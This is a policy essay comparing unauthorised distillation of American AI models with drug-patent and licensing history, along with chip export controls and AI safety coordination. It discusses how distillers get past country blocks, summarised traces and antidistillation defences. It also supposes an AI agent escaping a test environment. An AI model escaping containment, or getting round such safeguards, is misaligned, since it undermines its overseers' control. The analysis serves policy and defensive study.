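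The most direct test of how much American answers add would be to take one large base model, train one copy on those answers and another on the best available substitute, and put both through the same reinforcement learning. The comparison needs a substitute because a company that lost Claude could still train on answers from an open-weight model, its own older models or human experts. The Oxford experiment compared distillation with reinforcement learning alone, so it shows what a teacher adds but doesn't measure the advantage of an American teacher over other teachers.

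A second test would come if the American laboratories managed to shut the distillers out. If distillation is the core, the lag would grow within a generation of models, most of all among the six companies the agencies named. Z.AI's missed November date for GLM-5.5 could be an early sign, though tighter American limits on chips would also slow the company.

An easier check would use the laboratories' existing records, which show roughly when each suspected company asked about each subject. Anyone can then test how the company's next model improved. If a developer had gathered millions of coding answers and its next model had improved far more at coding than at mathematics, which the developer had asked little about, the agencies would have had a much better argument than the total number of tokens.

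## Withholding products and inputs

Anything Chinese developers learned from Claude's answers came from answers that Anthropic had sold to somebody. An owner that can't get a court or a foreign government to stop copying can still refuse to sell, or sell something less useful to a copier. It can also ask its own government to cut off the supply of a material the copier needs. Drug companies have long refused to sell in some countries, and the results show what refusing protects and whom it harms.

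### Drugs that arrive late or never

Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 new drugs that went on sale in the United States or Britain between October 1994 and October 1998, and checked when each reached 25 large markets. If every drug had reached every country, there would have been 2,125 launches. There were 1,167, or 55%. The United States got 73 of the drugs, Germany 66 and Britain 64, while New Zealand got 28, Portugal 26 and Japan 13. (The American and British figures are high partly because a drug had to go on sale in one of those two countries to be in the sample.)

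Countries where similar drugs were cheap, or sold in small quantities, got fewer new drugs and waited longer for them. Price mattered more than quantity. Some countries did even worse than their prices and market size would predict. The study's hazard ratio for Portugal was 0.156, meaning that at any given time, a drug not yet sold there was about 16% as likely to go on sale as one not yet sold in the comparison country. New Zealand's ratio was 0.185 and Japan's was 0.071, though Japan is a special case because its regulators then generally wanted trials in Japanese patients.

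A company usually refuses a low price in one country because it would lower prices elsewhere. Traders can buy the cheap packs and resell them abroad, as they did in Sweden, and many governments set their own prices by looking at what their neighbours pay. A low price in France could therefore cost a company money in both Britain and Italy. The company might do better to sell nothing in France while it keeps negotiating, even though it uses up patent time by waiting. Consistent with this, the EU countries from which traders were likely to export had the longest launch delays.

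The data can't show who caused a particular delay, because a government may also prefer to wait rather than pay. Slow safety reviews are a less likely explanation, because price had a similar effect on the 29 drugs that European regulators had approved for every member state at once, though that sample is small. One of the three researchers worked for AstraZeneca, which had an interest in blaming price controls.

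A much larger study, *Patents and the global diffusion of new drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016), reached a similar conclusion. It examined the launches of 642 drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002, and found that price regulation delayed launches while longer and broader patents brought them forward. Countries with strong patents may differ from others in ways that also attract drug companies, but the results generally held when the study corrected for this.

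The delays harmed patients, and the harm could be serious when a drug had no good substitute, although Danzon and colleagues did not measure the effects on health. In most cases the harm was a side effect of a price dispute, whereas Abbott withdrew from Thailand in response to the government's compulsory licences.

Withholding a drug from a country protected its price in other countries but did little to prevent copying. The molecule was already public in the patent, and a generic maker could buy a few packs for testing wherever the drug was sold. A company that stayed out of a country that allowed copying saved the cost of a launch but left the market to generic makers.

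Some companies in the United States hindered copying by refusing to sell their drugs to generic makers, which need packs of the original for bioequivalence studies. Celgene, among others, cited safety programmes that restricted who could handle the drug. Congress responded in 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic maker sue for samples.

### Refusing customers by country

An AI laboratory is in a stronger position than Celgene was, because nobody else can produce its model's answers and no law like the CREATES Act obliges it to supply a competitor. Its simplest option is to refuse customers in certain countries, as Anthropic does with China. A distiller who can't open an account gets no answers unless it buys through resellers, which should get it fewer answers for the same money and effort.

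Country blocks are only as effective as the identity checks that enforce them, and the evidence that they work is poor. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, compared with 3.4 million in its February disclosure. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the block did not keep Moonshot out.

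Honest Chinese customers lose access to the product, though they have better substitutes than Portuguese patients had, because Kimi and other Chinese models are only months behind. The laboratory also gives up a very large market, leaving Chinese developers with little American competition at home and income that helps pay for their next models.

### Hiding the reasoning

A laboratory can also sell answers but show customers only a summary of the reasoning trace, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A summary used to train a student model includes roughly the steps the teacher took but leaves out the false starts and checks in between. The Berkeley experiment suggested that a student mostly learns how the teacher sets out its argument.

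Customers lose some of the same information. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that summarising can add claims that were not in the original and obscure the steps an answer depends on. This leaves less information for people checking code or a legal argument, and for outside researchers studying how the model behaves. Summaries also have some benefits unrelated to distillation, such as keeping memorised passwords out of what customers see.

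Javaheri and colleagues tested how much protection the summaries give. They compared students trained on complete traces with students trained only on what could be worked out from the summaries and final answers. The second group did worse on hard mathematics problems immediately after distillation, but the two groups performed essentially the same once both had received the same reinforcement learning. The researchers got similar results after reinforcement learning with summaries from two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They had no complete traces from a third, Gemini Flash 3.6, for comparison.

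This fits the group's finding that a teacher mainly helps a student reach its first correct answers. An approximate account of the reasoning is enough for that.

The experiment was limited to mathematics and, again, to small students, perhaps a thousandth of the size of the largest Chinese models. It also left out the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons. But a summary contains the same information whichever student reads it, so it would be surprising if a larger student could do much less with it.

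A laboratory could go further and leave steps out of the answer itself, but it can't tell who is asking. A mathematician who wants a proof for a paper and a distiller who wants one as training data send the same request, and a proof with missing steps is useless to the mathematician.

Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject has worked better. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and the company says they defeated a competitor's attempt to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking ability. Security researchers lose a useful tool, but Javaheri and colleagues consider that loss reasonable in such a dangerous field. The same approach would be ruinous for programming, because many honest customers pay for Claude's help with the same work that MiniMax and Moonshot wanted from it.

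### Altering the answers

Other defences change the wording of the reasoning so that a student model learns less from it. The best known, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher towards words that would mislead a student, while trying to keep the final answer right. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier methods and shows how hard it is to do both. Antidistillation sampling cut one student's score on school-level mathematics by 38%, but it also cut the teacher's accuracy by 19%. Another method, DOGe, preserved the teacher's accuracy but cut the student's score by only 4%. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy to hinder distillation.

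The altered text can also be unpleasant to read. Hartman and colleagues print a trace that includes the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". A distiller can easily find and discard damage this visible, and Libon and colleagues showed that ordinary data cleaning significantly raised the student's accuracy.

Javaheri and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They altered a teacher's answers at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two weaker settings were almost as good as a student trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had never had a teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to students, and at that setting the teacher itself performed badly. Even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept.

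Newer methods avoid that loss by editing the trace after the teacher has finished, which leaves the final answer unchanged. Hartman and colleagues delete the sentences that steer the reasoning, such as plans and second thoughts. Li and colleagues compress the argument and rewrite it in denser prose. Both groups report that the edited traces produce weaker students. But Li's group based its method on a theory about how badly presented material hinders human learners, so the method would presumably hinder a customer trying to learn from the explanation. The group also trained its students by imitation alone, and Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier test of any defence that had added reinforcement learning. It is not yet known whether the newer methods would still work with reinforcement learning added, and the results for the older methods are discouraging.

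Companies already use some defences of this kind. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company was silently adding descriptions of invented tools to its model's instructions. Anthropic has also stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, a feature developers had used to control the reply's format. Whatever the company's reasons, honest developers lost the feature too.

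Libon and colleagues worry most about false confidence. A defence that has passed only a weak test may be worse than none if a company or legislator relies on it and neglects something better.

### Keeping the best model back

The surest way to prevent distillation is not to release the model, because a student model can't learn from one that nobody outside the company can query. But then all the potential customers go without it, including those who would have used it for medical research or to find flaws in their own software. The company also gives up sales during the few months when a model brings in the most revenue. As a compromise, it can serve only selected customers, but everyone else still has to wait.

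Holding back also works badly for a laboratory acting alone, because several companies sell models of similar ability, whereas the owner of a drug patent is the only lawful source of the drug. Constantin reports, from a Reuters investigation, that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that Google's and Meta's latest releases made them attractive substitutes. If that is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards partly redirected the copying to their competitors' models. Customers can switch too, so a company that makes its product worse to protect it risks losing them to a competitor that does not.

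### What delayed GLM-5.5

Reuters also reported on 26 November that the safeguards had slowed Chinese developers, which seems to contradict the laboratory tests. An anonymous source blamed the safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The person familiar with Moonshot, also anonymous, said they had slowed its work too. Neither company responded immediately.

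The missed November date is fairly well established, since two people confirmed it and, as The Business Times notes, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. The cause is much less certain. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, and an increase that large can cause delays for many reasons. People working on a late project may also like to blame outsiders. But saying that the work depended on answers from American models embarrasses Z.AI, so it is an odd excuse to invent. The account from Moonshot adds some support because it concerns another company. Together these sources make it likely that safeguards delayed both developers, but they don't show by how much or which safeguards were responsible.

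The Oxford experiments and the Reuters report can both be right. The experiments measured how much a student model learns from the answers it gets, and found that summarising or mildly altering those answers makes little difference in the end. Closing accounts and refusing questions on some subjects reduce the number of useful answers, but the experiments did not test the effect of this. Javaheri and colleagues also considered it cheap to compensate for summaries. If safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, lost access is therefore a more likely explanation than hidden reasoning.

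### The chip rule of 19 November

A distiller that has all the answers it wants from the teacher model still has to train the student model. Reinforcement learning, which undid the defences at Oxford, also needs more computing power than any other stage after initial training. The distiller's supply of chips therefore matters even when the teacher's owner has lost control of the answers.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, cites The Information as saying that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, aims to close this gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

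Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also applies to computing power for companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and for the foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. It covers data centres that take on such customers later, and centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials decide each application on its merits. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

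The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip speed. According to KIberblick, that equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

A comparison with DeepSeek's V3 shows what a developer could still do below that limit. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run, on chips of similar speed to the H100. On 750 of them the run would take

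2,800,000 ÷ (750 × 24) ≈ 156 days

So a company could repeat it in about five months without anyone needing a licence. But V3 is nearly two years old, and GLM-5.5 has more than four times as many parameters. The threshold leaves room for small models and experiments, including many distillation projects, but hardly any for a leading model.

The rule also requires licences for nearly all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, much as the United States used Section 301 to put pressure on governments that would not protect American drug patents. At the same time, the agency formally cancelled a 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some models' weights, which it had never enforced. American export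 policy has therefore moved further towards controlling chips rather than models.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 at around mid-2027. Officials may grant some licences, so the delay could be shorter. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe, where the same rule applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed because its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, is already partly running, though the rule could still delay GLM-5.5 further.

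### Chips and drug ingredients

Patent owners never had comparable control over generic makers. Many factories in India and China produce the active ingredients of medicines, and a company that can't get one chemical can often start from another, as Indian chemists did when their country's patent law protected only processes. The only input that patent owners controlled was the original drug, which generic makers need for testing. A generic maker needs only a few packs, and Congress eventually gave it a way to demand them.

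Advanced chips are much easier to control because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines that TSMC relies on. Each training run also needs thousands of chips for weeks, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, whereas a published student model is a file that anybody can copy. Controlling the input is therefore more practical when it has few suppliers and the finished product is free to copy.

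But the chip rule is less targeted than a court order against a generic maker, which stops one product. The rule slows a Chinese company that has never distilled anything as much as one that has. It also imposes costs on data centre owners in other countries, some of whom are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. It gives Chinese developers a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, so the control will probably weaken as those chips improve. The rule doesn't affect models already published.

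### When a delay is worth having

For a laboratory, even a short delay can be valuable. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month until a competitor matches it, $40 million a month after that, and nothing after a year. (These figures are invented.) If the match takes four months, the model earns

4 × 100 + 8 × 40 = $720 million

If safeguards add two months, the laboratory earns $840 million, or 17% more. Two more months would lengthen a drug's twelve years of exclusivity by 1.4%. But if the safeguards annoyed enough customers to cut the laboratory's revenue by a seventh, that would cancel the gain. This is a good reason to prefer measures aimed at suspicious accounts over measures that make every answer worse.

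The effect of a delay depends on whether it recurs as well as on its length. If safeguards make one model two months late and the developer then finds another teacher, it may release its next model on time and catch up. If the interval between Moonshot's releases doubles from six months to twelve, its next two releases take two years instead of one, and it falls further behind with each. Losing chips could slow every release in this way, but losing access to Claude probably would not while other good teachers are available.

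Delay helps a government worried about misuse only if somebody uses the extra time. Software is the most promising case, because companies with early access to a strong model can look for flaws in their own products, and most users install a fix within weeks or months. Even a short delay before GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, would have given more users time to install the fixes. Defences against biological weapons take much longer to prepare, because they depend on things like vaccine factories and laws on screening DNA orders. Two more months would achieve very little there unless the government had already begun the work.

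## Voluntary licences and negotiated access

Drug companies that could not block copies indefinitely have often sold licences to make them, on terms that kept the copies from the companies' most profitable customers. An AI laboratory could offer a similar licence to a developer that wants to distil its models.

### A lower price or a licence

A drug company can charge less in poorer countries, a practice economists call tiered pricing. In 2014 Gilead charged about $84,000 in the United States for a twelve-week course of its hepatitis C drug, sofosbuvir, and about $900 in Egypt. Under tiered pricing the company remains the only seller and decides how low the price goes.

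Under a voluntary licence, the patent owner lets other companies make the drug, and competition between them sets the price. Malaysia joined Gilead's sofosbuvir licence in 2017 and then paid only about $100 for the same length of treatment.

AI laboratories already use tiered pricing for ordinary users. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling a limited version of its ChatGPT subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, compared with $20 for its standard plan in the United States. But laboratories generally charge software developers the same price per token everywhere. A regional discount for developers would attract resellers, as GSK's cheap HIV drugs did, and they could relay a model's answers from Nairobi to Shanghai within a second.

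### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

Unitaid, the international health fund, set up the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. The pool negotiates a licence with a patent owner and then offers sublicences to qualified generic makers on terms it publishes. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Expanding access to medicines and health technologies* (2026) reports that 23 patent holders have signed agreements and 148 countries have benefited.

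Which countries a voluntary licence covers depends mainly on national income. In 2025, for example, the HIV company ViiV licensed a long-acting injection for 133 countries, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The licence covers every low-income and lower-middle-income country, all of sub-Saharan Africa, and countries where ViiV has no patent on the drug.

*Beyond Compulsory Licensing* (Liu, 2023) describes the licence that Pfizer gave the pool in November 2021 for its Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid. The licence covered 95 countries. Pfizer had the final say on each manufacturer and could keep its reasons for a refusal confidential. It charged no royalty in the 29 poorest countries. Elsewhere the royalty was 5% on sales to governments and 10% on commercial sales, waived while the World Health Organization's Covid-19 emergency lasted.

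The manufacturers could not sell the pill until the World Health Organization or a national regulator had approved their version. They had to report to the pool every three months and list on each pack the places where it could not be marketed. They could not make a sale if they should have suspected that the pills would reach a country where Pfizer held a patent and the licence did not apply. A manufacturer that improved the product owned the improvement but had to let Pfizer use it for free.

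### Gilead's licences

In September 2014 Gilead licensed sofosbuvir to seven Indian companies without going through the pool. They could sell it in 91 countries, which had 54% of the world's hepatitis C patients, according to Down To Earth's *Gilead signs agreements with Indian generic companies for hepatitis C drug*. The companies set their own prices, paid a 7% royalty and received the complete manufacturing process, according to Gilead's *Chronic Hepatitis C Treatment Expansion* (2015). By 2015 eleven companies had licences, including Natco, which had won India's compulsory licence for sorafenib in 2012.

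Gilead kept some control by requiring that ingredients come from licensed Indian suppliers, as the American campaign group Health GAP (2014) pointed out. The company also excluded many middle-income countries, including Thailand and Colombia, from its licensing.

The same complaint followed Gilead's licences for lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV infections. In October 2024 Gilead (2024) announced royalty-free licences for six manufacturers to supply 120 countries. The drug was already on sale as an HIV treatment, but Gilead had not yet applied anywhere for approval to sell it for prevention. Licensing this early saved time. The FDA tentatively approved the first generic, from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, about 16 months after it approved Gilead's own version for prevention. Tentative approval means that a drug meets American standards but cannot be sold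 in the United States while patents protect the original. The first supplies have reached Zambia, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026).

Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) gives the promised generic price as $40 a year per person, while Gilead's American list price is about $28,000. The campaign also warns that a shortage of the lenacapavir tablets people take when they start the injections could delay the rollout.

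The medical charity MSF objects that Gilead excluded Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru from the licences for lenacapavir, although all four took part in the trials that led to the drug's approval. Trial participants have a strong claim to the drug, but a weaker one to a low price for their whole country. Gilead probably excluded the four countries for commercial reasons, since middle-income governments such as Brazil's can pay something. In September 2026 Gilead agreed to supply excluded Latin American countries through the Pan American Health Organization, but Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no price, quantities or delivery dates.

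The lenacapavir licences also require resellers to hand over their customers' names and addresses, according to Health Justice Initiative (2024), a South African legal group. Health GAP (2025) says that the six manufacturers may not supply an excluded country even if that country has no patent on the drug or has issued a compulsory licence. Gilead's 2011 licence to the pool and Pfizer's 2021 licence to the pool both allowed exports to a country with a compulsory licence. Gilead got a tighter restriction on lenacapavir by negotiating without the pool.

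### What the pool changed

Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, followed 173 products for HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared the change in how often generic makers held a licence after a drug joined the Medicines Patent Pool with the change for drugs and countries outside it. Joining the pool made it more than five times as likely that at least one generic maker had a licence.

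To check whether the pool had picked drugs that generic makers wanted anyway, Galasso and Schankerman repeated the comparison using only drugs that the pool had tried to license. The pool had obtained licences for fewer than half of the roughly 80 drugs on its original list. They also compared countries just above and just below the income level at which patent owners tend to refuse coverage. Both checks gave similar results.

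The effect on sales was much smaller. In data that excluded sub-Saharan Africa, drugs in the pool were more than seven times as likely to have a licence, but licensees were only 40% more likely to launch them. The pool's licences cover a group of countries, so a company that wants to sell in five of them gets permission for the rest too. Patent owners also became less active in countries the pool covered, which offset some of the gain.

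*Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang, 2019), a working paper that became a journal article in 2022, made the same kind of before-and-after comparison using purchasing records from more than 100 countries between 2000 and 2017. It found that the pool raised the generic share of drugs supplied by 7%, according to The Conversation's *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system*. Companies outside the pool ran more trials of combinations that included pooled drugs, while patent owners in the pool shifted towards new compounds.

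This is good evidence that licensing for poor countries does not discourage research, but we can infer little from it about licensing in the markets that pay for the research, because the patent owners kept those markets for themselves.

The pool's annual report credits products made under its licences with preventing 2.2 million deaths, but that assumes patients would otherwise have had no such drugs. When the pool instead estimates what would have happened without its licences, it puts the number of deaths prevented at 62,000. That is still a large benefit for an organisation with fewer than 50 staff.

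### Whether owners license only under threat

Liu argues that the threat of compulsory licensing makes owners more willing to license voluntarily. When Pfizer signed with the pool, WTO members were still arguing over the proposed Covid-19 waiver. Liu also credits activist shareholders, but they presented their resolution at Pfizer's annual meeting in 2022, after the company had signed. The best evidence comes from Malaysia. Gilead added the country to its sofosbuvir licence in August 2017, when the government was considering a compulsory licence, which it issued the following month.

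Threats alone do not explain which countries get voluntary licences, because countries well able to carry them out are sometimes left out. Brazil had already issued a compulsory licence, but Gilead excluded it from both the 2014 and the 2024 agreements. Many of the countries that are always included could not make a drug themselves. The least developed countries do not have to enforce drug patents until 2033, so a patent owner gives up almost nothing by licensing there.

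Galasso and Schankerman offer another explanation for these cases. In a small, poor market, negotiating a licence can cost more than the licence earns, so an owner may license mainly for its reputation, and the pool reduces the cost by handling the negotiations. Threats probably help to explain why companies license at all and why some middle-income countries are added later, but market size explains most of the rest.

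*TRIPS to Where?* (Mermelstein and Stevens, 2021) reports that some critics see voluntary licences as partly a way to prevent compulsory ones. The lenacapavir licences support this view, because an excluded country that issues a compulsory licence cannot buy from the six companies best prepared to supply it.

### Distillation that owners already allow

Laboratories already permit some distillation, mostly inside their own products. In October 2024 OpenAI introduced a tool that lets customers train its smaller models on answers from its larger ones. Amazon announced a similar service that December, which included Anthropic's models. Customers can use the student model but cannot download its weights. OpenAI's business terms have also let customers train models that sort or classify data, if they do not sell them.

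Owners of open-weight models allow more distillation. Meta changed its licence in July 2024 to let developers train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, free of charge.

Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably under the two companies' partnership, and published Phi-4's weights in January 2025. OpenAI therefore seems to have tolerated a small open-weight student from a major investor.

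H.R. 8283, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would not restrict voluntary distillation licences. It calls authorised training "a legitimate research method" and sets no conditions on what the owner may permit. Anthropic could license Moonshot by private contract, and the querying that the U.S. government now condemns would no longer count as an attack, even if the student model had no safeguards. Allowing this makes sense in a law against theft but leaves a serious gap in one meant to protect national security.

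Programmes that share American AI with other countries let them use the models but give them no right to copy them. OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, helps governments build data centres and adapts ChatGPT to local needs. That July, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of packages that combine chips, models and applications.

### Terms for a distillation licence

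A licence to distil a closed model could borrow much of its structure from Pfizer's agreement with the pool.

| Subject | What the licence might require | How well anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training only on answers about agreed subjects, such as programming, and none on virology or hacking | Well for the licensed account, where the laboratory sees every prompt, but badly for answers bought elsewhere |
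| Price | A fee per token and a royalty on the student's sales | Easily for tokens; sales would need an audit |
| Safeguards | The student refuses the dangerous requests that the teacher refuses | Well before release, but users can remove safeguards from open weights |
| Testing | An independent body tests the student for dangerous abilities before release | Well, if the released model is the one tested |
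| Release | Hosted access only, or publication of the weights after an agreed delay | Easily, but nobody can undo a breach |
| Onward use | The developer does not pass on the answers or let others distil the student | Hardly at all |

When it tests the student, the independent body could record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Once the developer published the weights, anyone could recompute the code and compare. If the developer kept the student closed, outsiders could not see which file was running, so this check works better for open releases, which are riskier.

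The release limit would be harder to enforce than a limit on where a generic maker sells, because closing the developer's account would not withdraw a student model that had already been published. The laboratory could require a large deposit and keep it if the weights were published early, but no deposit would be an adequate remedy if the student could help someone make a weapon. The licence should therefore exclude dangerous subjects from the start.

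The laboratory would also want to know that the developer was not adding unlicensed answers from resellers, which only someone with access to the training records could check. Pfizer's agreement allowed it to send an accounting firm to inspect the pool's books each year, and an auditor acceptable to both sides could inspect the training records in a similar way. A Chinese developer would probably see this as handing its methods to a competitor.

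### Customers that both sides want

Gilead gave up very little by licensing lenacapavir for Zambia, because hardly anyone there could have paid the American price. Chinese AI developers, however, sell to the same customers as the American laboratories, often in the United States, so a laboratory that licensed them to distil its models would lose revenue it was counting on.

In the invented example used earlier to value a delay, a model's income fell by $60 million a month once a competitor matched it. A licence that let a competitor match the model one month sooner would therefore cost the laboratory $60 million. At list price, the 16 million answers that Anthropic complained about would have cost roughly $480,000. To recover its loss, the laboratory would have to charge about 125 times that price, and a developer would be unlikely to pay it while resellers offered the same answers at a discount.

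A laboratory could try to divide the market as Gilead did, by letting a Chinese developer sell the distilled model only inside China. Anthropic has no customers there to lose. But the developer would have to keep the weights closed and give up foreign sales, and companies such as Moonshot have built their reputations on open weights. In return, it might get reliable access, full reasoning traces and protection from sanctions. The trade would be worthwhile for the developer only if unauthorised distillation became much more difficult or expensive than it is now. Anthropic would also have to abandon its position that serving Chinese companies endangers national security.

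Developers in countries where laboratories earn little are more plausible licensees. A Kenyan company might want to train a small medical model in Swahili on Claude's answers, and a licence could limit the model's size and the subjects it was trained on. The weights might end up in China, but Moonshot could learn little from a small model that it could not learn from its own. Laboratories would probably set the same limits as drug companies and exclude any Indian or Brazilian developer good enough to compete with them.

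## Effects on AI safety coordination

If American laboratories refuse to license a developer, it can keep copying without permission, and its government can respond by withholding cooperation on a danger both countries face. Indonesia withheld cooperation on bird flu in 2007, and the dispute took four years to settle.

### Indonesia stops sending flu samples

Since 1952 national laboratories have sent samples of flu viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's specialist centres study how the viruses change, choose the strains that a vaccine should protect against and pass those strains to manufacturers. Countries supplied the samples free and got early warning of new strains in return. The manufacturers sold the vaccines to whoever could pay.

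By the end of 2006, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. It rarely spread from one person to another, but governments feared a mutation would change that. Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company, CSL, had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without asking. Indonesia would have had trouble buying it in a pandemic, because the world's factories could make well under a billion doses of flu vaccine a year and rich countries had already reserved much of the output. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples.

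The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that the country had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. Critics replied that it made little sense to treat a virus that can cross any border as national property, and that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Without samples, the WHO's scientists could not tell whether the Indonesian virus was adapting to people or whether vaccines under development still matched it. As distrust spread to other matters, Supari suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons, and Indonesia ended the work of a US Navy medical laboratory that had studied infectious diseases in Jakarta for decades.

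Indonesia sent only a few samples over the next few years, while the WHO's members negotiated. In 2009 a different flu virus caused a pandemic. Mexico shared its samples promptly, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, much as Indonesia had predicted.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, agreeing to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. A manufacturer that wants those samples must sign a contract with the WHO. A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, selling another 10% at affordable prices or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the virus-sharing network also pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year.

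No flu pandemic has tested these contracts. The framework is not a treaty and covers only flu, so during the Covid-19 pandemic countries shared viruses without any promise of vaccines in return. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic products available to the WHO and donate at least half of that. But the members left the detailed rules on sharing samples and benefits to a later annex, and decided that no country could sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex. In negotiations, many developing countries wanted binding contracts with everyone who used the samples or their genetic sequences, while countries with large drug industries cared more about keeping access quick and open.

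Like a virus sample, a report of an accident with an AI model is most useful to people other than the sender, who may get nothing for it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that one of its AI agents has escaped from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software. American companies could fix the flaw if they heard about it in time. But the laboratory has good reason to keep quiet if American officials might use its report to argue that the model is dangerous, or to work out which American model it learned from. An AI version of the flu framework could promise the laboratory early access to any fix that others develop from its report, and forbid governments from using the report in a sanctions case.

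The comparison is imperfect because CSL made its vaccine from an Indonesian virus, whereas Chinese developers supplied none of the material for Claude. American companies do use Chinese models, though. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor admitted this only after developers noticed Kimi's name in the system's responses.

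China could respond to restrictions by telling its companies to stop publishing weights. That would hurt American start-ups, but it would also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, so it would harm safety less than Indonesia's decision did. It would be more worrying if Chinese laboratories stopped reporting accidents or sharing test results, because outsiders could then lose track of the risks, as the WHO's scientists lost track of Indonesia's virus.

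### The argument that restriction makes AI safer

Supporters of restriction argue that it keeps dangerous abilities out of student models that lack the teacher's safeguards, and that it preserves the American lead, which gives American laboratories time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, puts the second claim in a simple mathematical form by modeling a race between teams to build a very powerful AI.

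In a version with two teams, each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which equals the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the higher score wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 for a team that values either side's safe victory equally to 1 for a team that considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

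Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by an amount *d*, and that the leader chooses a level of care *s*. The follower can win only by taking less care than *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected value of just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So it has no reason to cut corners as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d / e

The most care the leader can take without provoking the follower is therefore its lead divided by the enmity between them. A lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a limit of 0.4. Widening the lead to 0.3 would raise the limit to 0.6, but if the measures that widened the lead also raised enmity to 0.75, the limit would stay at 0.4.

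The formula is useful even though real laboratories don't race to a single finish line and nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because it includes both the lead that restricting distillation protects, which supporters mostly talk about, and the hostility that restriction causes, which opponents mostly talk about.

### Whether a student keeps the safeguards

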